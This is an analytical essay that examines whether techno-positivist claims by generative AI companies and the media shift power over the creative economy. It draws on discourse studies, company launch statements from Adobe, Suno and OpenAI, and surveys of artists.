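# Techno-Positivist Claims about Generative AI and Power over the Creative Economy

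## The argument and what it would take to show it

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or video after training on large collections of existing works. The companies that sell these models, and much of the press, say they make creative work faster, easier and open to everyone. In *Generative AI and Creative Work*, Caramiaux, Crawford and colleagues (2025) argue that these claims fit a "techno-positivist vision" and tend "to assert power over the creative economy and culture".

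Part of the argument is about language, and part is about cause and effect. The researchers read press articles and company product descriptions, which is a good way to find out what people say about AI and art but a much weaker way to find out whether anybody gained or lost power as a result. For example, an illustrator's fees may have fallen since 2022, when the popular text-to-image programs came out. Perhaps her clients absorbed the message that pictures ought to be quick and cheap. Or perhaps the programs simply draw well enough for what her clients need, and she would have lost the same work without any slogans. Scholars call the message discourse, meaning the recurring ways in which people describe a subject in public, including what they leave out and whom they quote. Its effects are difficult to separate from those of the programs themselves.

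### Techno-positivism, techno-optimism and solutionism

Caramiaux and colleagues use "techno-positivist" in their abstract without defining it. The techno-positivist vision can reasonably be defined as the view that new technology is progress in itself, so its spread into a field needs little further justification. The term has little to do with the philosophical school of positivism.

In *The Techno-Pro Attitude*, published in Communications of the ACM, computer science lecturer Robin K. Hill examined a position very close to this one. She tried to reconstruct how technology executives conclude that their products are good: there is a lack, any lack is a problem, problems should be fixed, our technology is smarter or more efficient, and therefore people should adopt it. None of the premises she tried supported the conclusion. She concluded that the approval comes first and the reasoning,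 if any, follows. The claim that a product brings certain benefits is factual and checkable, but Hill finds that the further step, that the product is good and so belongs in the world, goes unstated. The essay is short and she surveyed no executives, so it helps define the attitude but doesn't show how common it is.

In *Techno-Optimism* (2022), the philosopher John Danaher defines techno-optimism as the stance that good outweighs bad in the world, or will come to, and that technology is a large part of the reason. In its strong form, the good is certain to prevail by a wide margin, and technology is both necessary and sufficient for that. In its weak form, the good may prevail by a small margin, and technology matters but isn't decisive. An argument for either form needs four premises: that the facts are or will be a certain way, that certain values are the right ones to judge them by, that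 the good outweighs the bad on those values, and that technology is a main reason why. Danaher thinks nobody can defend the strong form, but he offers a modest defence of a version that depends on what people choose to do.

Danaher's definition of techno-optimism requires that the good prevail, not just that technology make things better. Peter Königs draws attention to this choice in a reply to Danaher. Danaher's reason is that small improvements are too weak a ground for optimism, because a bad world in which everyone gets one more ice cream a week is still a bad world. By his definition, most product advertising is not techno-optimism. An AI company that promises quicker video editing is promising an improvement in one tool, whereas Danaher has the whole of technology in mind. Its advertising can still be techno-positivist if the company assumes that film-makers ought to want the tool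 because it is new and faster.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gives a full statement of techno-optimism in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He writes that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology", and he calls AI a universal problem solver. He denies being a utopian, but his view of technology's role is close to Danaher's strong form of techno-optimism. He argues that productivity growth lowers prices, which leaves buyers with more to spend, and that the new demand creates new work. He also claims that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, which goes beyond optimism and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to wait.

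In an excerpt from his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*, published in Policy Options, Evgeny Morozov uses "solutionism" to mean the habit of recasting complex social situations as neat problems with computable answers. He objects mainly that the situation may never have been a problem, because inefficiency and ambiguity are often virtues. His example is online courses in which students grade each other's work and never meet a teacher. Such courses may be a good way to deliver facts cheaply, but in his view that was never the purpose of education.

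Techno-optimism and solutionism are different beliefs, though two scholars writing in The Conversation treat them as one and Andreessen holds both. Danaher thinks techno-optimism is most credible when good institutions select and check the technology, but a solutionist has no interest in such oversight. A program that edits film automatically illustrates how the two beliefs differ from each other and from techno-positivism. An optimist expects such programs to help bring about a world in which the good outweighs the bad. A solutionist assumes that the hours spent editing were a defect in film-making. A techno-positivist thinks studios should have the program because it is new, and that editors who object must justify their objection.

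### The creative economy and the politics of its name

The creative economy is made up of the markets where people make, sell and distribute art, music, film, writing, design and games. Much of the work is freelance or on short contracts, a pattern for which *Re-evaluating creative labor in the age of artificial intelligence* (Öztaş and Arda, 2025) cites UNESCO and the World Bank. The rights holder, meaning whoever owns the copyright, is often a label, publisher or studio rather than the artist, so a settlement that satisfies rights holders may not improve artists' position.

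Governments have drawn the boundary more widely. The British list had thirteen sectors, and Creativity, Culture and Education's *Creative industries mapping document 2001* lists software and antiques alongside film and music. The list dates back to 1998, when Tony Blair's new Labour government published its first Creative Industries Mapping Document. The government defined the creative industries as activities that originate in individual creativity, skill and talent and can create wealth and jobs through intellectual property.

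The origin of that vocabulary is unusually well documented because Jonathan Gross of King's College London interviewed the people responsible twenty years later. The film producer David Puttnam, who had funded an informal think tank around the Labour Party, told Gross in *The birth of the creative industries revisited* (2020) that the big shift was "moving the words from the arts to the creative industries". It got politicians to see the arts as a possible engine of the economy rather than something "nice to have". The change came late, as the media scholar Nicholas Garnham observed that Labour's documents before the 1997 election still used the term "cultural industries". Gross found the same wording in a speech Blair gave in February 1997, even though its title referred to the creative economy.

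Critics have long objected to the term "creative industries". Öztaş and Arda attribute to Garnham the argument that policy-makers wanted to turn cultural policy into industrial policy to raise employment and GDP. Hesmondhalgh (2008) goes further in *Cultural and Creative industries*, arguing that the term represents a refusal of the critical analysis that went with "cultural industries", and that using it without qualification signals an accommodation with neoliberalism. He adds that this accusation alone is not a sufficient critique. By contrast, Creative PEC's *Cultural Policy in the Time of the Creative Industries* (2024) credits two decades of classifying and measuring with prompting productive, if fraught, debates about policy. *The creative economy* (2016) traces the idea's spread from Britain to the European Union and the United Nations, and into institutions such as the BBC.

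This is the best precedent for the thesis of Caramiaux and colleagues, since a small group changed the words and a government began to treat the subject differently. But the change of wording may deserve only part of the credit. John Myerscough had already written books on the economics of culture, and the Treasury had dismissed them. The phrase caught on under a party that was anxious to look modern and competent with money, had tied itself to its predecessor's spending plans, and could take up the creative industries at little cost. King's College London's summary of the study lists the ideas of particular people among the causes, alongside changes in the wider economy, the party's repositioning and the machinery of government. People who helped to coin the phrase also have some reason to remember it as decisive, and witnesses disagree about who pushed for it. One civil servant remembered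 a drive from the prime minister's office, whereas Chris Smith, the culture secretary, remembered having to persuade a reluctant Blair.

### What a generative AI company needs

Öztaş and Arda point out that the old definition places the source of the creative industries in individual skill and talent, and that generative AI puts the need for both in question. The models still depend on other people's skill, however. A developer trains an image model by showing it many pictures with descriptions and adjusting it until it can produce pictures to match new descriptions. Stable Diffusion, a 2022 program, was trained on 2.3 billion images, of which the writer Andy Baio examined 12 million. Caramiaux and colleagues list the discovery of copyrighted art in such collections as one cause of the artists' backlash.

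Besides works to train on, a company needs computing power, both to train the model and to produce each picture or song a customer requests. It also needs a way to reach users. OpenAI found one in November 2022 by offering ChatGPT as a web page that anyone could try. Adobe already had one in Photoshop, where several of the designers whom Öztaş and Arda interviewed used the AI tools. Whoever controls one of these resources, such as a record label, a data centre owner or an app store operator, may be able to charge the company for it or refuse access. How easily they can do so depends on concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market.

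### Four kinds of power

"Power over the creative economy" is too vague to test because it covers at least four abilities, and a company may have one without the others.

Setting the agenda means deciding which questions people discuss and how those questions are described. Puttnam's group had this kind of power. A company would have it too if it got a parliament to debate AI training as a matter of innovation when musicians had hoped for a debate about pay.

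Setting the rules means deciding what the law allows. In copyright, the main thing at stake is a training exception, which lets developers copy protected works to train models without permission. Some exceptions include an opt-out, so they apply unless the rights holder has reserved the work. The choice of rule determines whether the developer must act to use a work or the owner must act to withhold it.

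The power to set prices and terms shows in what creative workers earn and what they have to sign. It depends largely on each party's outside option, meaning what they get if no deal is made. An illustrator with three other clients can refuse a low fee. If every client also has a passable image generator, the client's outside option improves and hers worsens, even before they negotiate.

Finally, somebody sets the standards for what counts as good work, finished work, or a reasonable time to wait for it. Caramiaux and colleagues describe five preferences in accounts of AI and creative work, each ranking one way of working above another, such as efficiency over exploration. They worry that AI will establish lower norms for quality, delivery time and price. If clients adopt such a preference, they will apply it even to artists who have never used an AI tool.

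### How talk might lead to power

Scholars of technology have several accounts of how descriptions of the future help to bring it about. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, defines a sociotechnical imaginary as a vision of a desirable future that a group shares, institutions stabilize and people act out in public. The creative economy is itself a fair example. *AI's influence on the Creative and Cultural Industries* (Kofler, El Moussaoui and Jamet, 2024) describes an "economic imaginary" of creativity that statistics helped to hold in place, and the 1998 mapping was meant to supply such statistics. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) argues more generally that common stories about AI shape negotiations over its design, use and regulation.

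Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford proposed a more specific mechanism in 2020, which they called "enchanted determinism". As Caramiaux and colleagues summarise it, people come to see a technology as both magical and beyond human control, which lets companies deflect responsibility for its effects. Crawford also co-wrote the 2025 article, so its agreement with the earlier work is not independent confirmation. Such talk need not be sinister. Danaher suggests that optimism may be worth keeping up because it encourages people to work towards the future they hope for.

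Applied to creative work, the argument needs four things to happen in order:

1. Someone makes a claim about AI and creative work.
2. The media repeat it.
3. Lawmakers, clients, investors or workers take it up.
4. Their decisions change who decides.

Companies publish these claims, so it is easy to show that they make them. Two claims matter most. The democratisation claim is that generative AI opens creative work to people who lacked the skill, time or money for it. The inevitability claim is that AI will be adopted in creative work whatever anyone decides, so refusal is pointless. Either could be true, and a true claim can also shift power. Showing that a company exaggerated therefore proves less than critics sometimes suppose.

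Repetition is harder to establish, because newspapers and companies can arrive at similar language independently. Rehak notes that journalists, politicians and the public could try ChatGPT for themselves as soon as it came out, and a reporter who watches a program write a passable poem in seconds may call it fast without taking the word from a company. The useful evidence is about sources and timing, such as whom an article quotes and whether a phrase appears in the press before or after the company uses it.

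Evidence of uptake would be people giving the claim as a reason, in the record of a parliamentary committee, a client's brief or an investor's memo. Interviews can also help. In the autumn of 2023, Öztaş and Arda interviewed fourteen professionally trained creative workers from Turkey, who saw AI both as an opportunity for their own work and as a requirement for staying in the market. People who had accepted the inevitability claim would see AI this way. But the study recruited only people who already used generative AI at work, so it left out anyone who had refused it. And a designer who feels that she has no choice may have picked up the feeling from the press, or from a client who now sets shorter deadlines. Uptake can also fail. Caramiaux and colleagues think the dominant story feeds artists' fears and may discourage them from using the tools inventively, which would not help a company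 selling to artists.

The last step requires a comparison that few studies can make. A study would have to show that control over a fee, a licence or the final cut has moved from one party to another, and that it would not have moved without the techno-positivist claims.

### The rival explanation

The main alternative explanation is that what the technology can do and investors' money would have produced the same outcome, whatever anyone said about it. Some clients will buy fewer pictures from people if a program can make a usable one in seconds for almost nothing, and investors will fund that program if they expect a return.

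The earlier history of computer-made music and art gives the alternative some support. Lejaren Hiller was composing with a computer in 1956, and Harold Cohen later built AARON, a program that made drawings on its own. In 2018 Christie's sold an image, publicized as the first artwork by an AI, that was made with a generative adversarial network, an earlier kind of image model. Grand claims about machine art were already circulating, but they had not been enough to bring the tools into ordinary commercial use. That happened only with the text-to-image programs of 2022, which anyone could operate by typing a sentence.

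Andreessen would add that the outcome is a good one. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of its value and the other 98 per cent goes to society. If that holds for generative AI, it would be a serious reply to the claim that the companies keep all the gains. It would still leave open how the 98 per cent divides among studios, audiences and illustrators. A person can also benefit from cheap films as a viewer while losing any say over the films she works on.

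Capability and capital are also weaker explanations for the specific terms on which generative AI is developed and used. A model's skill at drawing may explain why a client uses it, but not why its developer has to pay for training images in one country and not in another, since the model draws equally well in both. Something else must explain that difference. Techno-positivist talk is only one candidate, and lobbying budgets, older law and the strength of unions should all be considered first.

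A further complication is that talk about AI raises capital. Rehak recalls that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and their colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal that described a research programme and asked for funding. Caramiaux and colleagues, drawing on Meredith Whittaker, add that technology companies rebranded machine learning as AI in the 2010s with their customers in mind. A company that persuades investors that AI will transform film can use their money to build a better video model, which then wins clients who never heard the pitch. Someone who looked only at the clients would attribute the whole effect to the model's capability. To find out what part talk played, one would have to ask the investors what they believed when they invested.

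## What companies and media say about creative work

In *Generative AI and Creative Work*, Caramiaux and colleagues studied what people read about AI and art by searching the web much as a curious reader would. They knew of no database of such articles, so they paired each of three phrases ("Art AI", "Artist AI" and "Creative AI") with six words: articles, news, posts, innovations, products and companies. They ran the resulting 18 queries on both Google and Bing, asked for pages from 2020 onwards, and kept the first 90 results from each search, assuming that few people look past the ninth page. This could have produced 3,240 results, and they had 1,720 after removing duplicates.

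They then narrowed the collection to sources that had published more than five articles on the subject over four years, and removed academic papers and tutorials. This left 188 articles from 19 sources. They added 19 product descriptions from the websites of companies that sell generative AI for creative work.

The researchers used inductive coding, which means they labelled passages as they read instead of starting with a fixed list of themes. They grouped the resulting 102 labels into five themes, one for each of the preferences, or value pairs. For each pair, they describe an unstated assumption in the texts and an effect they expect it to have on creative work.

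### The five value pairs

Some companies and media favor automation over manual creative work. In 2023 a writer in Fast Company called generative AI tools "creative factories" and expected creative efficiency to "multiply astronomically". A start-up featured in TechCrunch that year described making visuals as complex, manual and dependent on specialized skills, and offered to automate all of it. Both assume that creative work is a procedure that an algorithm can take over. Caramiaux and colleagues object that artists can't see how the algorithm arrives at its results and so lose some of their autonomy. They don't oppose automation itself. Harold Cohen and Vera Molnár automated parts of their own drawing because it suited their art, but Caramiaux and colleagues argue that the motive today is productivity and profit. They infer that motive from the history of industry, not from anything companies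 or users told them.

*Efficiency over exploration.* The music company AIVA offers new songs in more than 250 styles "in a matter of seconds". Lumen5, which sells video software, complains that editing takes "a lot of small tweaks and fine tuning" and promises to automate them. Both companies assume that art takes too long and that speed and quantity are fair ways to judge it. The researchers counter with studies of artists who work with AI and value its accidents, which sometimes lead to a new style but are less useful to an artist in a hurry. Their example from Runway, a video company, is weak. Runway's claim that it brings "research into production within weeks instead of years" sounds more like a boast about its own engineers than a view of how long a film should take.

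*Concept over execution.* "Let your creativity flow, and make AI do the rest" is the slogan of Descript, another maker of video-editing software. Boomy, Leonardo.AI and Synthesia all offer to "unleash" creativity. On this view, the idea is the creative part and carrying it out is a chore. The writer Ted Chiang, whom the researchers quote at length, argued against this view in The New Yorker, saying that art requires choices at every scale. Someone who types a short prompt for a ten-thousand-word story has made very few of them, so the program must fill in the rest by averaging other writers' choices or imitating one writer's.

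This is probably the best objection in the study, because it concerns how much a prompt can contain and doesn't depend on anyone's motives. It applies less to a user who rejects forty versions and rewrites the forty-first. The preference for ideas over handiwork is also much older than generative AI, and the researchers suggest that postmodern art shares it. They mention the artist Anna Ridler, who exhibits the thousands of images she collected to train a model alongside the model's output. Ridler compares building a dataset to craft, which is repetitive, anonymous and less well regarded than art.

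A 2024 Forbes article predicted that freelancers who save time with AI could "take on more work or offer lower prices to their clients", and presented both as benefits. This assumes that the value of creative work lies in how many pieces are finished rather than in the process of making them. Caramiaux and colleagues reply that artists need time to refine their work and that they develop by making it. They fear that clients will get used to the faster and cheaper version.

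*Short-term over long-term skills.* Photoroom describes its photo editor as simple enough "to be used without any training". The chief executive of Picsart told Fast Company that things that used to take years to learn had become easier and faster. In Wired, Kevin Kelly wrote that most users of image generators are not professional artists, "and that's the point". The researchers take such remarks to imply that learning to draw or compose is no longer worth the time, and they worry that training will decline if the skills lose their value. But someone who generates a funny picture for a birthday card, and would never have gone to art school, may still think artistic training is worthwhile. To show how far the claims go, the researchers also cite a 2016 essay and a 2018 World Economic Forum report, both of which predate the period they searched.

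### One slogan taken apart

Boomy invites people to "create original songs in seconds, even if you've never made music before". It appeals to two of the value pairs here by promising efficiency ("in seconds") and a skill with a low barrier to entry ("even if you've never made music before").

Boomy's sentence implies automation without mentioning a machine. Nobody can write, perform and record a song in seconds, so a machine must be doing most of it. "Create original songs" names the product and omits the making of it. This fits artefact over process, but only weakly, since anyone selling a way to make songs would mention songs. Concept over execution is missing, because Boomy doesn't ask customers to have an idea, and they would have little room for one anyway. Liam Pram and Fabio Morreale left Boomy out of their study of AI music programs, *Opening Musical Creativity?* (2025), because Boomy's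 users pick from categories, such as tempo and genre, and can't describe what they want.

That accounts for the first half of each pair, but Caramiaux and colleagues supply the second half themselves, which makes the word "over" harder to justify. Boomy promises speed without calling slowness a fault, and it welcomes beginners without saying that musicians' training was a waste of time.

Companies sometimes rank creative work themselves. In Axios' *AI-made music startup Boomy launches* (2021), Boomy's founder, Alex Mitchell, boasted that people with no experience were getting a song onto Spotify "in 15 minutes, instead of weeks or months". He compared songs with photographs, which were rare when making one took a darkroom, equipment and money, and he saw no technological reason why a song should be harder to make. Mitchell treats the time it takes to write a song as an obstacle, like the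 price of a darkroom, and so ranks fast songwriting above slow. This ranking is clear from his interview, but the slogan alone is too short to show it.

### Launch statements of 2025 and 2026

In the nearly two years since the study, Adobe has become more explicit. In April 2026 it introduced an assistant that carries out long sequences of steps in Photoshop and its other programs, so that creators can "direct outcomes in their own words" (Adobe, 2026). In *Introducing Firefly AI Assistant* (2026), Adobe grants that learning its tools has long shaped how people create, but complains that this craft "raised the barrier to entry and widened the gap between idea and output". In that sentence, Adobe itself ranks concept above execution and short-term skills above long-term ones. Two months later, Adobe (2026) wrote that creators constantly say the hardest part of the job is finishing their ideas,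 not having them. It offered to remove "friction between imagination and finished work".

How well Chiang's argument about small choices applies to Adobe's claims depends on what Adobe means by friction. Adobe's *More time to spend on your craft* (2026) lists organizing files, adapting a design to new formats and updating versions among the tasks to hand off, and observes that few people became artists to do them. Chiang's argument hardly applies to exporting a poster in twelve sizes. It applies much better to the April announcement, which includes building an image "piece by piece, pixel by pixel" among the burdens.

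The change over time is clearest at Suno, which generates songs from typed descriptions. In its sponsor profile for a music technology conference, ISMIR's *Suno* (2024), the company wrote, "No instrument needed, just imagination. From your mind to music." Past announcements listed on its blog alongside Mikey Shulman's *Suno raises $400M+ Series D at a $5.4B Valuation* (2026) advertised "full, two-minute songs in seconds" in March 2024 and "total creative control" for artists in June 2025. That September, Suno (2025) called itself "a music company empowering artists" when it launched an editing program for everyone from professional producers to aspiring artists. Shulman, Suno's chief executive, said the program did not prescribe a way of working, so that "human talent can remain front and center", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno just launched its own DAW*.

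By September 2026, Shulman was promising a future "with human creativity at the center" (*Introducing v6*, 2026). One of the three new models, v6-wild, is "built for exploration" and deliberately less predictable. This complicates the idea that companies prefer efficiency to exploration, since Suno is selling the kind of accident that Caramiaux and colleagues want to protect. However, only paying subscribers get v6-wild. Shulman recommends the free model for its speed and for making it "easier than ever to turn an idea into a song".

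Suno appears to have begun courting professionals harder without changing what it tells beginners. In *Introducing v5*, the release note for its 2025 model, Suno promised tracks in "seconds, not minutes" and an interface that "eliminates friction between idea and execution". In the months before v6, its consumer homepage, *Make any song you can imagine*, still offered a complete song in under a minute with "no experience needed". On Apple's App Store, Suno told people in 2026 that they needed "no instruments", just their "creative vision", almost word for word what it had written in 2024.

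Suno also had a commercial reason to praise human musicians, whatever its executives privately believe, because it needs record companies as partners. It developed v6 with Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe, and Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) describes it as trying to transform its relationship with the music industry.

OpenAI took a different approach with Sora 2, a video model that it launched with a social app. In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the company wrote that it had designed the app "to maximize creation, not consumption", and it looked forward to "a completely new era for co-creative experiences". The "co-" seems to refer mainly to friends, who could put each other into videos and remix the results. The announcement has little about saving time and almost nothing about professional film-making. OpenAI had written of an earlier version, in *Sora is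 here*, that it hoped people would "explore new forms of creativity". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, made a bigger claim for Sora 2. PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Video Model Generates Audio and Has Its Own App* (2025) quotes him as saying that creativity could be about to undergo "a Cambrian explosion" and that the quality of art could rise drastically with it. OpenAI withdrew the Sora product on 26 April 2026, less than seven months after launching Sora 2.

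Runway (2025) promised "limitless creative freedom and precise control" when it announced its Gen-4.5 video model. In a banner on the same page, the company also introduces its newer agent as "your new creative partner".

Caramiaux and colleagues believe that accounts of AI art used to emphasize replacing artists and now emphasize augmenting them and working with them. They offer this as an impression and don't compare early articles with late ones. The companies' own pages support the claim about current accounts better than the claim about earlier ones, because the earlier texts contain little open talk of replacement. Suno was already addressing both shower singers and charting artists in 2024, and Picsart's chief executive was calling AI a "copilot" in 2023. The emphasis on control has grown, but the division of labour is largely the same as in Descript's slogan, where the person has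 the idea and gives directions and the program does the rest. A company can therefore adopt the language of collaboration and still place concept above execution, as Adobe has done in the same year.

### How well the study supports its conclusions

The choice of search terms probably made the coverage look more commercial than it was. Nine of the 18 queries included "innovations", "products" or "companies", and none included "copyright", "jobs" or "protest". Using Google and Bing to select the articles is defensible if the aim is to learn what an ordinary reader would find, but search engines favor popular sites. Their rankings also change from month to month, so the same queries would return a different collection today.

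Other research on the press suggests that this matters. Kołodziejska and Paliński (2023), in *Between Techno-Optimism and Techno-Skepticism*, gathered 3,732 articles that had circulated widely on Twitter between January 2020 and June 2022. The articles came from ten outlets, including Wired, Forbes and TechCrunch, which Caramiaux and colleagues also quote. Kołodziejska and Paliński read 100 of them closely and found optimism about what technology could do alongside scepticism about the people in charge of it, especially their pursuit of power. But their subject was digital technology in general, and they searched for topics such as equality and sustainability, which draw critical articles just as the term "products" draws promotional ones. Neither study shows how positive the press is as a whole.

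Dropping occasional publishers may have skewed the sample more. Together with the removal of academic papers and tutorials, it eliminated about nine in ten search results. A technology site can easily publish six articles on AI art in four years, while a local newspaper, an illustrators' union or a painter with a blog might publish only one. Caramiaux and colleagues report that artists are largely absent from the coverage, but excluding occasional publishers may have removed some of them.

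The paper describes its reading of the articles as subjective and calls this both a strength and a limitation, which is normal for work of this kind. But the word "dominant" is hard to defend, because the paper never reports how many of the 188 articles express each preference, or how often two readers agreed on a label. Every example it quotes of preferring efficiency over exploration comes from a company, so a reader can't tell how far journalists share that preference. Some of the sharpest criticism in the paper comes from the press: Chiang in The New Yorker, Rob Horning in Art in America, and Jason Farago, who wrote in The New York Times of "insta-kitsch image engines".

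The "impacts" listed for each value pair, such as a decline in training, are forecasts. Confirming them would require studying clients, wages or art schools.

*Generative AI and Creative Work* lists four of its five authors as working at Microsoft, three of them in its research division. The fifth, Caramiaux, was at the French research organization CNRS and Sorbonne University. The paper is critical of the industry, even though Microsoft sells generative AI. The product descriptions it quotes come from specialist companies such as Lumen5, Boomy and Photoroom, and none come from Microsoft. This may not be deliberate, but it means the examples reveal little about how the largest companies describe creative work.

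### Speed and ease as ordinary selling points

A company might reply that its product really is fast and easy, and that it would be strange not to say so. Paint manufacturers advertise acrylics as quick-drying without being accused of promoting an ideology. Robin K. Hill distinguishes showing that a product has a certain benefit from showing that it belongs in the world, and a company can do the first without doing the second.

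People who make pictures for a living do seem to want the speed that generative AI offers. Swift and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *A Value-Oriented Investigation of Photoshop's Generative Fill*, analysed 566 posts about the feature from online forums for creative professionals. Users found it helpful for touching up, extending and combining images, and it made their work more efficient. But they also felt that it undercut skills they had honed and took pride in, and that it made human art harder to tell from the algorithm's. The users themselves, and not just scholars interpreting advertisements, see a conflict between efficiency and craft, and many of them use the feature anyway.

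In Adobe's (2026) survey of more than 16,000 creators, 75 per cent said creative AI is integrated into or essential to how they work, and 85 per cent said they always want to make the final creative decision themselves. Adobe sells the tools and ran the survey, so the 75 per cent figure deserves some caution. The 85 per cent figure is less flattering to a company that sells automation, although Adobe cites it in support of its design.

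The reply works for some statements but not others. Pram and Morreale use the political scientist Michael Freeden's idea that ideologies try to fix the meaning of words people would otherwise argue about. "Seconds, not minutes" doesn't do this, because it is a claim about a computer program that anyone can check by timing it. But when Adobe describes learning its tools as a barrier, it assumes that the learning is not part of the art, and artists disagree about that. The most techno-positivist sentence in these launch statements isn't about art. OpenAI wrote in its Sora 2 announcement that robots and programs that simulate the world would transform society and "accelerate the arc of human progress", which no feature of a video app could establish.

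By this test, much of the advertising that Caramiaux and colleagues collected is ordinary salesmanship, and a smaller part is ideology. They would probably answer that salesmanship, repeated often enough, affects clients' expectations in the same way as ideology. That may be true, but their study can't show it because it includes no clients.

### Two objections to "democratization"

Caramiaux and colleagues find that companies claim to have democratized creativity by removing the need for skill. They object that the claim could backfire, because if training declines and artistic careers become even more precarious, only people with financial backing will be able to pursue them.

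In his analysis of popular stories about AI, Rehak argues that "democratization" ought to mean that communities control or help to design a technology, whereas companies use the word to mean broad access to it. He thinks real control is feasible for small, specialized systems but illusory for large ones. Building a large model takes worldwide data collection, expensive training, and human moderation and feedback, much of it outsourced to poorer countries. The developer must repeat these steps to keep the model up to date. Rehak compares such models to nuclear power because only powerful organizations can run them, while everyone else leases access.

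The two objections are independent. Generative AI could open creative work to millions of people and leave them all dependent on a few companies, in which case Rehak would be right and Caramiaux and colleagues wrong. Or artists could run the models themselves through a cooperative and still find that nobody pays for trained illustrators. Rehak also uses a different kind of evidence. He writes about AI in general, draws on existing scholarship and selected examples, and calls the result a spotlight rather than a systematic survey, so he can't show how often companies make the claim. Pram and Morreale also conclude that inclusivity often serves as marketing, but they can't show how often companies make the claim either, because one of their criteria for narrowing 35 music programs to four was that the developer had explicitly claimed to democratize music.

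Rehak's point about leasing nevertheless describes recent events well. Shulman announced in September 2026 that Suno would retire all its previous models as v6 became available, so musicians who preferred the sound of an older model had no say. People who had learned to make videos with Sora lost the product altogether. Rehak may be too quick, though, to dismiss models that people can download and run on their own computers. He is right that their users still lack the data and money to build such a model from scratch, but a company can't retire a copy that is already on somebody else's computer.

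## Whose views reach the public debate

Most artists don't publish launch statements, so the public usually learns what they think from the people reporters choose to quote. Caramiaux and colleagues found few artists among the voices in the articles they studied. Other researchers have studied the question using different material.

### Who speaks in the news

Media researchers call the ability to put one's own case in the news "standing". If an article about illustrators losing work quotes three executives and no illustrators, the illustrators lack standing. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker note in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* that powerful people are more likely to have standing, and that prominence, resources and effort also help. A company launching an image generator is well placed on all these counts. It chooses the launch date and has staff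 to take reporters' calls. When an illustrator's best client stops writing to her, there is no event that a newspaper would report.

Zai and colleagues measured standing, or whose interpretations appear, in news coverage of AI generally. They collected articles from November 2020 to November 2022 in one quality paper and one tabloid from each of the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Eleven coders marked each interpretation of AI and noted who had offered it. Journalists supplied 62.6 per cent of the interpretations, business people 13.4 per cent, scientists 11.5 per cent and politicians 3.2 per cent. Business people supplied about 36 per cent of the interpretations that did not come from journalists.

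Readers got a different picture of AI's economic consequences depending on whom newspapers quoted. Business people were negative in 14 per cent of their statements on the subject, compared with 44 per cent for citizens, interest groups and experts from outside science, although this second group made only 59 such statements. A newspaper could therefore make its coverage more negative by quoting different people, even if its reporters' own views of AI stayed the same.

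The coders had no category for artists, and the collection ends about two weeks before ChatGPT came out. More recent evidence from Denmark isn't about art either. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) coded 498 articles about AI in companies and recommends that the media hear from more types of sources, investigate AI's promises in practice and give more space to non-use of AI.

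Kołodziejska and Paliński point out that technology publications often feature activists, such as Evgeny Morozov and Shoshana Zuboff. But a well-known critic of Silicon Valley may have quite different concerns from an illustrator, so sceptical coverage can still leave artists out.

### What artists told a survey

Judging whether the debate omits artists' views requires knowing what those views are. Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues (2024), in *Foregrounding Artist Opinions*, surveyed 459 artists between March and September 2023. About 62 per cent agreed that AI models are a threat to art workers, 45 per cent agreed that they are a positive development for art, and about 22 per cent agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a program can be good for art and bad for the people who make it for a living.

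The artists came closest to consensus on disclosure, with four in five wanting developers to reveal in detail which works they had trained on. They were much more divided about ownership. When asked to imagine that someone had used a model to make a picture recognizably in their style, 41 per cent agreed that it should belong to the artist, 39 per cent to the user, and 27 per cent to the model's creators.

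When asked about payment, 23 per cent of the artists, the largest group, said they didn't need to profit but didn't want for-profit companies to profit either. Another 18 per cent would have donated their work for training. Lovato and colleagues write that half the artists needed no compensation but cared who was profiting. Their figures support only the first part of that claim, since 51 per cent chose an answer without payment but just 29 per cent chose one that objected to somebody else's profit.

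These artists are friendlier to AI than one might expect from stories about an "artist backlash", which is a point in the companies' favor. However, the sample was loosely selected. The researchers recruited through social media, artists' groups and flyers at the University of Vermont, then added people from a commercial survey panel. Any adult who identified as an artist or worked in a related field could take part. Only nine respondents were illustrators, whose trade is among the most exposed to image generators. The programs have also improved a great deal since 2023, and opinions may have changed too.

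### A map of the debate

Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein (2025), in *When Algorithms Meet Artists*, used a computer to compare the survey with the public debate. In their revised version of July 2026, they ran 17 Google queries, such as "AI art impact on artists", and kept the relevant documents from the first page of results. This gave them 125 documents from 2013 to 2025, including news articles, podcasts, legal filings and academic papers. They excluded Reddit and Twitter, and split the documents into 1,736 short passages.

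A language model turned each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Such models learn to give similar lists to passages with similar content and wording, so the distance between two lists indicates how different the passages are. The researchers reduced each list to five numbers to make it manageable. Because the reduction gives a different result each time, they ran it 30 times and averaged the distances.

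A clustering program then divided the map into groups of neighbouring passages, which are the study's "topics". The researchers had to set the number of topics in advance, and chose 20 after testing other numbers. Two people and four language models then read passages from each topic and named it.

Finally, Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein added the artists. They took the survey answers of 252 practising artists in the United States and used fixed templates to turn each answer into a sentence, such as "I agree that AI art models are a threat to art workers". The answers covered five themes: threat, utility (whether AI is a positive development for art), transparency, ownership and compensation. The researchers placed the resulting 1,259 statements on the map.

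About 95 per cent of the artist statements fell into two topics, "AI Art Authenticity and Human Creativity" and "AI as Creative Collaborator". Fifteen of the 20 topics, which made up 58.2 per cent of the discourse, contained no artist statements. These included two topics about copyright and one about tools that artists use to protect their pictures from AI training. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein call the debate "verbose on artist rights and silent only with respect to artist voices".

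They measured the crowding in two ways. One is the compression ratio, which is the number of different positions within a theme divided by the number of topics they fell into. The artists held 24 positions on ownership, all in one topic, so the ratio is 24. Their 37 positions on compensation fell into five topics, so the ratio is 7.4.

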